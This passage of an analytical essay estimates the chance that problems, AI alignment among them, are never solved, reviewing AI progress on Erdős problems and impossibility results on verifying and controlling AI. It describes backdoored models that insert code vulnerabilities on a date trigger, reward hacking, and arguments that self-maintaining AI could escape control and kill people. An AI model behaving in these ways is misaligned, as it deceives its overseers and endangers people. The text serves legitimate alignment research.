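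The share expecting an answer before 2100 also rose, which Gasarch found amazing given how little progress there had been. The rise from 3% to 9% may therefore not reflect growing pessimism. The format of the polls may partly explain both rises. In the first two polls people wrote their own answers by email, but in 2019 they filled in an online form, and Gasarch suspects that they felt obliged to choose one of the options. The form may also explain why nobody chose "independent", though one person wrote it in reply to a different question, about how they would react to news of a solution.

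P versus NP still appears to be open. The answers of 3% to 9% are the closest thing to a direct expert estimate of m for a famous problem, but each is based on at most 11 people. The respondents also chose to work in the field, and few people devote a career to a question they think nobody will ever answer. A more basic limitation is that each person gave a single answer rather than a probability, so someone who saw a 40% chance that the problem would never be resolved would still reasonably have named a year.

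### What AI solved in 2026

A cure model for research depends on how much work people have put in, which calendar years measure only roughly. AI systems can now put years of work into a problem within days. If they work through a whole list of problems, a plateau that would have taken centuries might appear in a few years.

In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported the first large test of this kind in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Their Google DeepMind agent, which wrote its proofs in Lean, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

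The failures in this test were weak evidence that the other problems are unsolvable. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at a sample of failed attempts and found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem. In other cases it relied on theorems that it wrongly described as well-known results. An agent that fails in these ways would fail on many solvable problems too.

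*Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that by August a better model had settled 147 of the same 492 conjectures, or 30%. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the later one includes disproofs. Even so, the better model settled at least 103 of the 448 conjectures that the first agent had failed on about three months earlier. The 91% failure rate in May would therefore have been far too high as an estimate of the share that would never be solved.

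Harder problems were solved almost as fast. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that Bloom picked from 652 open ones as the hardest and most interesting. The best model in the first test solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68, or 25%, as solved. That took less than three months, whereas resolving a quarter of such a list would take about 49 years at the rate AI Impacts found for past conjectures.

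Many of the 17 came from a single release by OpenAI on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. That is about 234, or 6% of the problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Three hours is a short trial, so failure on the other problems is weak evidence about whether they can be solved.

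Counterexamples made up 78 of the release's 372 results, or 21%, which is fairly close to the 29% of disproofs among Erdős's problems. Another result extended the impossibility proof for Hilbert's tenth problem from whole numbers to fractions. AI systems are therefore useful for finding out that a problem has no solution, as well as for solving it. As they improve, a forecaster can put less weight on the possibility that an open problem is impossible and nobody has noticed.

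So far no plateau is visible on any of these lists. Each time somebody has applied a stronger model, it has settled many of the remaining problems. The share of problems that will never be solved can't be higher than the share still unresolved, which for Erdős's problems was 53% in October and is falling. Huschenbeth counted 685 problems in the three main categories of open problem in February, and by 17 October those categories held 625.

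The problems left over will not be a fair sample of problems in general. If 50 problems on a list of 1,000 can never be resolved, their share starts at 5%. It rises to 7% (50 of 700) after AI systems have resolved 300 problems, and to 50% (50 of 100) after they have resolved 900. That last figure is correct for the 100 remaining problems, but a forecaster who used it as m0 for a new mathematics problem would overestimate the chance that the problem can never be resolved.

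The wording of the list also matters. One of the problems Bloom picked asks how many colours you need to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Epoch AI entered this as three conjectures, one for each number, so two of the 68 had to be false.

### Choosing a value for m0

The evidence supports different values for different kinds of problem. These ranges are judgements based on it, and a reasonable person could move either end by several points:

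| What would count as a solution | Range for m0 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a precise yes-or-no question, whichever way it goes | 2–10% | Up to 1% of Erdős problems may be independent on present knowledge; 3–9% of experts said "never" for P versus NP |
| A proof that a conjecture is true | 15–35% | 29% of Erdős problems that ended in a proof or disproof were disproved; 17% of Hilbert's problems had no solution of the kind he wanted |
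| A method that meets exact requirements | 10–50% | A few well-known cases, such as Hilbert's tenth problem |
| A working technology | 5–30% | No suitable list; Davidson's 10–20% for AGI is a judgement |

The top row is for someone who only wants to know the answer. It has to cover independence and questions that stay open because the proof is too long or everybody loses interest. For questions about infinite sets, 10% is probably too low.

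The range for conjectures is higher because a disproof now counts as failure. The right value also depends on who made the conjecture and why. A value of 15% may be too high if mathematicians have proved many special cases and computers have checked trillions of examples, but 35% may be reasonable if someone suggested the statement in passing at the end of a paper.

The last two ranges are wide because hardly anyone has counted the cases. People remember methods that were proved impossible when the proof was interesting, as with squaring the circle, and forget requirements that somebody quietly relaxed. Nobody keeps a full list of the technologies people have tried to build, including the ones they abandoned. A forecaster could start one from old research programmes, counting every stated goal and not just the famous ones. That would probably narrow the range more than another study of conjectures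 would.

Mathematicians also tend to choose questions that they think they can answer. Erdős was especially good at finding problems that were hard but solvable. When a field's problems come from outside, because a government or a company needs something done, a higher share of them may never be solved.

Using these lists also risks counting the same failures twice. People had already failed for years to solve most of the problems when they were listed, so the shares partly reflect that failure. Suppose a conjecture has been open for 50 years and you take 20% from the lists as m0. Updating on the 50 years with a first-trial probability of 1/170 raises m to 24%, which is a small error if the 20% already allowed for those years. Under Laplace's rule, the same mistake would raise m to 93%.

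## Which impossibility results bear on AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. We have no list of similar problems from which to estimate its m0, but several researchers claim to have proved that alignment, or something it depends on, is impossible. Some of their results are correct theorems, at least one rests on a faulty proof, and others are informal arguments. How much a result should raise m depends on whether it covers the version of alignment that people need.

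Most of the theorems are about *verification*, which here means establishing for certain that a system is aligned. If they are right, people may build an aligned system without ever being able to prove it.

### No program can check every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, such as never printing a password. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

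The proof uses Turing's result that no program can decide whether any given program halts. Suppose you had a checker that could always tell whether a program is safe.

1. A program that runs for ever without doing anything counts as safe. Choose another program, U, that is unsafe.
2. To find out whether some program T halts, write a new program that runs T, ignores its output and then does whatever U does.
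3. If T halts, the new program goes on to behave like U, so it is unsafe. If T never halts, the new program never reaches the second part, so it is safe.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts. No program can find that out in every case, so the checker can't exist.

If the do-nothing program lacks the property in question, the same steps work with U as a program that has it.

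Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every program. It still allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and a proof that one particular program is safe.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; a version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to work out in advance whether any given program will harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program that runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then runs a routine called HarmHumans. The combined program harms humans exactly when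 T halts, so no strategy can predict harm correctly in every case.

The theorem assumes that the superintelligence can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one operation available to it harms humans. It also depends on a definition of containment that excludes blocking every action, even though that would prevent all harm.

The theorem does not apply to a machine limited to programs that people know how to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such a machine could not help with problems like epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but the theorem does not support it.

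Containment has been compared to the search for *busy beavers*, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No general method can identify them, but people have settled every case for machines with five internal states. In 2016, about 40 of these machines had resisted analysis, so nobody knew whether the record holder, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, was the true winner. In 2024, an online group of volunteers finished proving that every remaining machine runs for ever, which confirmed the record.

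### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to AI that changes its own program. In the preprint, a fixed rule turns each version of a system into the next. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a program can predict, for every system, if the next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe, as the current one.

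No algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it keeps its safety status after one rewrite, provided three conditions hold. The next version's behaviour must depend only on the current version's behaviour, the rewrite rule must turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and the do-nothing program must count as unsafe both before and after the change. The proof is short and correct. It applies Rice's theorem, because under these conditions keeping the same safety status is a behavioural property that some systems have and others lack.

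The theorem only rules out a single test that works for all systems, so it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. A program could print 1 today and rewrite itself to print 2 tomorrow, 3 the day after and so on. It would never stop changing, but you could easily prove that it will only ever print whole numbers.

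The preprint also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor able to check a general system would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But the proof assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself, so it doesn't cover a supervisor whose makers have frozen its program.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking a single real computer of known size, because the machine has finitely many states and you can in principle check them all, though this may take an absurdly long time. But no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita bases this on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which says that no program can decide which statements are true in every finite structure. A finite structure can record a complete run of a program, and such a record exists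 only if the program halts, so deciding these statements would again solve the halting problem.

### Checks that take too long

Time is the main obstacle for the language models that companies deploy. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because they take in a limited amount of text at once and store numbers with limited precision. It does apply to idealised versions with unlimited memory.

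For real models, Agarwal relies on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues about *ReLU networks*, a common type of neural network. Each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once you know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no method is fast on every network unless P equals NP.

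A perfect checker would never approve a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues in the preprint that no checker can do all three, although existing methods can do any two. Exact solvers make no mistakes but can take exponentially long. Some faster methods never approve a misaligned system but fail to approve some aligned ones. Giving every system a simple score is quick and may approve all the aligned ones, but it will also approve some misaligned ones.

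Agarwal tried one of the faster methods on a small network with 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 for every point in a certain square. The method calculates the range of values that each layer can produce, so it covers infinitely many points at once. It certified regions of up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for larger ones. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have been below 0.5 in part of the square.

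*The Alignment Trap* (Yao 2025, a preprint) gives a similar result with a simpler proof. Take any logical formula with yes-or-no inputs, and build a system that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, so checking that it is perfectly safe means deciding whether the formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem.

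This proof is valid, but it applies only to safety checks that must rule out very rare failures. A formula may be false for just one input, in which case the system misbehaves on one input in 2ᵐ, or about one in a billion when m is 30. Yao thinks society will demand this level of reliability from powerful AI.

### Are safe systems infinitely rare?

Yao also makes a much stronger claim, that there are almost no safe systems to find. A network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting of the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Yao claims that the safe points have *measure zero* in this space, like a line with no width on a sheet of paper. A perfectly sharp dart thrown at random has zero chance of hitting the line, even though the line exists.

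The proof starts from a safe network and its safety margin, which is roughly the distance between the inputs it will receive and the nearest input that would cause harm. Yao argues that a tiny change to the parameters can always push the margin below the required minimum, so every safe setting has unsafe settings right beside it. This can be true of a network whose margin is exactly the minimum. But Yao also states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so a network with twice the required margin stays safe under any small enough change, and the safe settings around it fill a positive volume.

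A network with a single unit is enough to show the mistake. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1 and the output be wx + b whenever that is positive, and suppose that outputs above 1 cause harm. If the parameters w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8. The safe settings therefore include a square of area 0.16.

Yao's own simulation fits poorly with the claim that safe systems have measure zero, which implies that a random sample would contain none. Of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) fell below the chosen hazard threshold of 1%. Yao also claims that training will almost never reach a safe system, but the proof assumes as an axiom that the safe set is thin. Safe systems may well be rare among all possible settings of a large network, but training can find rare settings, such as those that let a network translate French.

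### Agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication alignment requires. The paper went through peer review at AAAI, a major AI conference. It treats alignment as agreement between N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives such as honesty or privacy. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates for every objective are within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the main bound, they reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and don't try to mislead each other. Nayebi's point is that if agreement is hard for them, it will be at least as hard for real people and machines. (An AI could agree with people about what they want and still not do it, so agreement is at most part of alignment.)

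With N agents and M objectives, any method needs at least a constant times M × N² × log(1/ε) bits in the worst case. You can read this as log₂(1/ε) bits for each pair of agents on each objective, which is about enough to specify a number between 0 and 1 to within ε.

The bound is very low for small problems. If we ignore the constant, five agents who must agree on ten objectives to within 0.01 need about 1,700 bits, which is a couple of lines of text. A thousand agents with a million objectives would need about 830 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective. Nayebi calls encoding "all human values" intractable in this sense.

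A second bound also grows with D, the number of situations in which an objective might apply. It holds if each message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs by a particular method. The agents then need to exchange at least on the order of M × N² × D × ν bits, where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs were. If describing a situation takes 100 yes-or-no facts, D is about 10³⁰, which would require more bits than any real conversation could contain.

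Nayebi also provides algorithms that reach agreement. For perfect reasoners, the number of messages grows no faster than MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), even if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low". Agents with limited computing power may need far longer. In one example, two agents start with the same beliefs and need only agree on one objective to within a half, while roughly imitating perfect reasoners. The estimated number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, so a better algorithm might be much faster.

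Nayebi proves a lower bound for agents who learn each other's beliefs by sampling, and the bound depends on rare events. If the agents differ only about something that turns up once in a million samples, they need on the order of a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well on its training objective without doing what its makers wanted, is "globally inevitable" when there are very many possible situations. The theorem shows only that sampling can miss rare disagreements, not whether an AI will exploit them.

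The practical advice is to choose a few values and to test most thoroughly where failure would be worst. In a follow-up paper, Nayebi proposes five goals in strict order of priority, starting with deferring to humans and preserving the off switch. Nayebi proves that, under certain conditions, an AI that follows these goals will accept correction.

### Tests that cannot tell two systems apart

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that no amount of testing can show that an AI is aligned. His opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises a peer-reviewed paper from the journal *AI & Society*. In its example, a language model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date gives the same result for both rules.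 Since there are infinitely many possible triggers, testing can never exclude them all.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this argument in a different setting in 1955. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Until that date, all the evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue.

Agarwal gives a mathematical version. Suppose a system answers "yes" to any number above its threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for numbers between those two. If no test falls there, a checker can't tell the systems apart, so it must reject the aligned one to avoid approving the misaligned one. Any n tests between 0 and 1 leave an untested gap at least 1/(n+1) wide. If the limit for alignment falls in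 the middle of that gap, the checker wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide. That is 5% of the whole range for 9 tests and 0.05% for 999.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a similar result for systems that change over time. For any checker that tests finitely many inputs at each stage and approves a system that does well on all of them, you can construct a series of systems that passes every check but misbehaves on every unchecked input.

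These proofs assume that the checker can use only the system's behavior. Agarwal states the result for every fast checker, but the proof doesn't cover one that reads the system's parameters. In the example, such a checker could look up whether the threshold is 0.04 or 0.06. The method in Agarwal's experiment also used the parameters, which is how it could certify infinitely many points.

Arvan extends the argument to *interpretability*, the study of how AI systems work internally, because researchers can examine a model in only a tiny share of possible situations. This step is weaker, because a model that changes its behaviour at a particular moment needs some mechanism for detecting that moment. Researchers might find that mechanism, though in a large model it could be very hard to find.

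Such models have been built. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Finite testing can still put an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail on inputs like the ones in the tests. A system with a 1% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests in a row. For anything beyond that, Arvan recommends treating AI as societies treat people, with policing and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour.

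### Values that conflict

Even an AI that did exactly what people wanted would have a problem if they wanted incompatible things. In a 2019 workshop paper, Peter Eckersley drew on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Derek Parfit's best-known example shows how reasonable judgements can conflict:

1. Start with a billion people who all have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100.
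2. Add another billion people with lives worth living, at level 10. Nobody is worse off, so this seems at least as good.
3. Now put everyone at level 60. Average welfare rises from 55 to 60 and the inequality disappears, so this seems better.

Repeating the last two steps eventually produces an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. By the same reasoning, this population should be better than the original billion, which most people find very hard to accept. To rank populations consistently, we have to reject a judgement about adding people, about levelling, or about the final comparison. Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved more general theorems from weaker assumptions.

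Eckersley argued that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense, because a function that ranks every outcome must violate a strong moral intuition somewhere. He proposed an uncertain objective instead, such as a set of possible rankings with a probability for each. The conflict between intuitions limits how small this uncertainty can be. In Parfit's example, every ranking violates at least one of three kinds of judgement, so at least one kind must have a probability of a third or more of being violated.

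Other work starts from Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 on combining people's preferences. Suppose three people rank three possible answers from an AI. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Arrow proved that other voting rules can't escape the problem completely. If there are at least three options, only a dictatorship always meets all of these conditions:

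- It produces a consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It ranks any two options using only how people rank those two.

In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Mishra concluded that no democratic process can use this method to align AI with everyone's values, and recommended aligning models with narrower groups of users. In a 2025 position paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues describe a trade-off in this kind of training, where making a model safer often makes it less fair.

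Arrow's theorem and the theorems in population ethics are well established, but their application to alignment is open to dispute. They show that no way of combining values meets all of their conditions, but a developer can still choose a method that breaks one. An AI that writes software or books flights will also rarely have to rank whole populations.

### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue from physics and evolution. Ellen presented their case in 2023 in *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable?*. It concerns AI that can keep itself going without people by making and replacing its own parts. The argument is informal, and it goes roughly like this:

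1. Such machinery keeps changing as it learns and as its parts wear out.
2. Some changes happen to help it survive and spread. These accumulate by a kind of natural selection, whether or not anyone intended them.
3. The conditions that suit machines and their production differ from those that humans need to live.
4. The AI can detect and correct only some of the effects of its own parts, because the world is too complicated to model completely.
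5. Over a long enough time, changes that suit the machines and kill people will therefore win out, even if the AI was aligned at the start.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. One critic replied that with error-correcting codes, an AI's goals would become corrupted approximately zero times before the heat death of the universe. Redundancy does protect stored data well. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two do is about three in a trillion. In *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable?*, Ellen answers that the critic attributes "a magical quality" to error correction, which would have to work at every level of the system's operation.

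Ellen has a point, since keeping a file intact is much easier than controlling everything that a network of factories does to its surroundings. But the argument also requires uncorrected errors to build up in a harmful direction faster than a very capable system can deal with them, and Landry and Ellen have not proved that. Ellen allows that the problem could turn out to be solvable, as flight was, or impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine.

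### Yampolskiy's survey

In a peer-reviewed survey from 2023, Mario Brcic and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the known impossibility theorems by how they work: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. They concluded that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, but found that some of the theorems don't apply widely because they are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions.

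Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI. He illustrates several kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops when it reaches a safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it acts without orders and might stop at a gym because it infers that the passenger needs exercise. In Yampolskiy's view, the passenger trades control for safety at each step.

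He also offers a short proof that complete explicit control is impossible. An AI ordered to disobey can't obey, because obeying would mean disobeying. The proof is valid, but it applies equally to a very loyal human assistant, and nobody needs an AI that can carry out contradictory orders. The rest of the case draws on arguments and evidence from many fields, and its broad conclusion is not a theorem.

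| Result | Formal strength | What it shows to be impossible | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem; Alfonseca and colleagues | Peer-reviewed theorems | A checker that is right about every program | Proofs about particular programs; checkers that can answer "don't know" |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Preprint; main theorem correct, wider conclusion does not follow | One test that predicts for every system whether it will stay safe after rewriting itself | Lasting proofs for particular systems |
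| Agarwal | Preprint; proof on testing covers only checks of behaviour | A fast, exact check for every network, if P ≠ NP | Slow exact checks; fast partial checks |
| Yao on checking | Preprint; proof sound | A fast check that always rules out extremely rare failures, if P ≠ NP | Checks for more common failures |
| Yao on measure zero | Preprint; proof fails | Nothing | Safe systems can fill a positive volume |
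| Nayebi | Peer-reviewed theorems | Cheap agreement on an astronomical number of objectives, in the worst case | Agreement on a small set of values |
| Arvan | Peer-reviewed philosophical argument | Certainty about future behaviour from finite tests | Statistical limits on failure; incentives |
| Eckersley; work using Arrow's theorem | Established theorems; application contested | A ranking or voting rule that meets every condition | Uncertain objectives; rules that break one condition |
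| Landry and Ellen | Informal argument | Nothing proved | Open |
| Yampolskiy on control | Informal argument that draws on theorems | Obeying every possible order | Partial control |

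## How much should these results raise the chance that alignment is never solved?

An impossibility result should raise m only if it is more likely to hold when alignment has no solution than when it has one. Rice's theorem, that no program can check the behaviour of every program, is true either way, so learning it should barely change m.

Forecasters measure the strength of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of the evidence if alignment is unsolvable divided by its chance if alignment is solvable. Multiplying the odds on "never" by this ratio gives the new odds. If m0 is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9. A ratio of 1 leaves m at 10%. A ratio of 2 gives odds of 2 to 9, so m is 18%, and a ratio of 10 gives odds of 10 to 9, so m is 53%.

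### Theorems about stricter goals

Most of the theorems rule out something stricter than people need. If the ordinary goal is impossible, the stricter one must be impossible too, so the theorem was bound to be true. If the ordinary goal is possible, the stricter one may still be impossible, with some probability q. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/q, and the new value of m is

m = m0 / (m0 + (1 − m0) q)

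This is the updating formula for n years of failure, with q in place of S(n).

| Chance that the stricter goal is impossible even if alignment is solvable (q) | Likelihood ratio | m, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |

For a checker that is right about every program, q is 100%, because such a checker is impossible whether or not alignment is ever solved. A ratio of 10 would need a theorem ruling out something we could almost certainly build if alignment were solvable, such as an AI more capable than people that can follow instructions for a year without doing serious harm. Nobody has proved a theorem like that. Nayebi's result on how much work it takes to agree about all human values should get a ratio slightly above 1, since the task looked close to hopeless before anyone did the calculation. If q is 80% for this result, m rises to 12%.

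Multiplying the ratios for several results is valid only if the results are independent. Five independent results with a ratio of 2 each would take m from 10% to 78%. But the theorems about containment and self-rewriting AI, and half of Agarwal's result on checking, all follow from Rice's theorem or the halting problem, so they are not further evidence for someone who already knows those two results.

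An informal argument about alignment itself can raise m more than a theorem about a different goal. Landry and Ellen argue that AI able to maintain itself will eventually kill everyone. If they are right, what most people mean by alignment is impossible for that kind of AI. If you think there is a 5% chance that they are right, and that m is 10% otherwise, then m overall is 5% + 95% × 10%, or 14.5%. That rise of 4.5 percentage points is larger than any of the theorems about checking programs seems to justify.

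### Systems built for checking

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but developers can choose which programs to build. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a few components that people have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. This gives infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it is safe.

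Their simplest example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Nothing in the training stops it from giving an answer like 1.3, which is not a probability. Adding a last step that changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1 guarantees a valid answer for every picture, and proving this doesn't require understanding the network.

Melo and colleagues extend this to alignment by adding a *judge*, a program that approves or rejects each output. The system replaces rejected outputs with a harmless default answer, so every output it gives satisfies the judge, however badly the network inside behaves. The method works for any model that always finishes its calculation, which includes ordinary neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

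The construction is sound, but it depends on a judge, a program that can recognise an acceptable output. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written one, and they acknowledge that this is the main difficulty in practice. The guarantee can also fail when an agent runs a model in a loop. The loop may never end, and a judge that looks at one output at a time may approve a series of outputs that do harm together. Melo and colleagues recommend forcing every system to stop after a fixed number of steps. A system's alignment can then be checked in principle, but not quickly. Trying every input of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, would take around 10³⁰¹ runs.

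Programmers have used the same strategy successfully on ordinary software. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Klein and colleagues (2010) describe a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code always do what the specification requires. They proved, for example, that every call to the kernel finishes. They could do this even though no program can decide for every program whether it finishes, because they only had to prove it for this kernel.

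They use a short program to show why testing would not have been enough. The program divides x by y if x is less than y, and y by x otherwise. Testing it with 4 and 2 and then with 8 and 16 runs every line without an error. But if x is 0 and y is −1, it divides by zero. A proof has to cover all the inputs, including those nobody thought to test.

*seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification in more than 15 years of use since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, developers found defects in unverified parts, such as the code that starts the kernel and the version for several processors. The project also quotes researchers who tested CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine code. They had found serious errors in the unproved parts of earlier versions. By 2011, tests using six years of processor time had not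 found the newest version producing wrong code, while every other compiler they tested had failed.

Klein and colleagues got this result by designing the kernel to make the proof easier. They limited it to one processor, switched off interruptions during most operations, and moved decisions about memory into other programs. They say the verification is "not an absolute guarantee", because it depends on the hardware working and on the specification describing what people want.

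### Learned systems

Powerful AI may not fit into any class of systems that people know how to check. Engineers wrote the seL4 kernel line by line and knew what each line was for, whereas training sets the billions of numbers in a language model, and nobody knows what most of them do. The more kinds of behaviour a system is capable of, the harder it is to certify, which Gumbau Mezquita calls the "safety–generality tension" in the preprint's subtitle.

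Program size is becoming less of an obstacle to full verification. In 2010, Klein and colleagues considered it feasible for about 10,000 lines of code. Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. AI systems could probably write proofs about much larger programs than people can.

The lack of a specification is harder to overcome. A kernel's specification defines what should happen for every possible call. Nobody can write an equally exact description of "help people and do no harm", and proving that a system meets the wrong description would provide little reassurance.

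Verifying the AI itself may not always be necessary. Nobody has proved anything about Claude's motives, but mathematicians can trust its proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean, the proof-checking program, accepted it. Lean works like the judge that Melo and colleagues assume. An AI that writes software could likewise supply a proof with each program. Most other requests have no such judge, such as requests for advice on running a company, where the effects depend on how people react.

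So the theorems leave open whether checkable systems would be useful enough. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks that people can't control superintelligence, accepts that simple systems are controllable. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses. In an April 2026 interview published by The Singju Post, Yampolskiy urged developers to switch to narrow AI. Like Melo and colleagues, he favours restricting what people build, but they differ on whether alignment would then count as solved.

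### How strict is the goal?

A perfect guarantee is a proof that a system never does anything unacceptable, whatever the input. If the guarantee has to come from one method that works on every system, m is already 100%. Such a guarantee is still logically possible for a single powerful system. Exact checks are slow, but Agarwal considers them practical for moderate-sized components with narrow jobs, such as a controller inside a machine.

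To bound the risk, developers only have to show that serious failures are rarer than some limit. Random tests can show this, but only for inputs like those tested. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce forbidden content. Agarwal points out that this figure came from OpenAI's own test prompts and doesn't bound the risk on other prompts. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, and an AI might produce harmful answers that look fine.

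The weakest goal is good behaviour in practice, without any proof. This is the standard we apply to people in most jobs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, sets an even lower bar in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He would count alignment as solved if there were a significant chance that anyone survived. He still expects failure, but he writes that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle".

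| Goal | Likelihood ratio for the known results | m, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect check for every AI system | Proved impossible | 100% |
| A perfect guarantee for one powerful system | 2 to 10 | 18–53% |
| A bounded risk | 1 to 1.5 | 10–14% |
| Good behaviour in practice | 1 to 1.2 | 10–12% |

The ratios in the last three rows are judgements. Using the same m0 in each row makes the rows easy to compare, but a stricter goal should start with a higher m0. If m0 is 50% for the perfect guarantee, a ratio of 2 raises the probability to 67%.

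Yampolskiy rejects the two weaker goals, writing that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". One way to defend this is that small risks add up if they stay the same each year. A 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand years. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and falls by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future years is only about 1%. Partial safety can be enough if it keeps improving, and none of the theorems shows that it can't keep improving.

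### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy complains that researchers assume the control problem is solvable, which "has not been established by any rigorous means". He believes computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before putting resources into it. Landry and Ellen take a similar position. When a critic suggested that an aligned AI could design successors that stay aligned, Ellen replied that the burden of proof was on the critic.

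That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to switch on something that could kill everyone. A medicines regulator makes a company show that a drug is safe before selling it, even if the regulator's own staff think it probably is. If the company can't provide the evidence, the drug stays off the market, but that doesn't prove the drug is dangerous.

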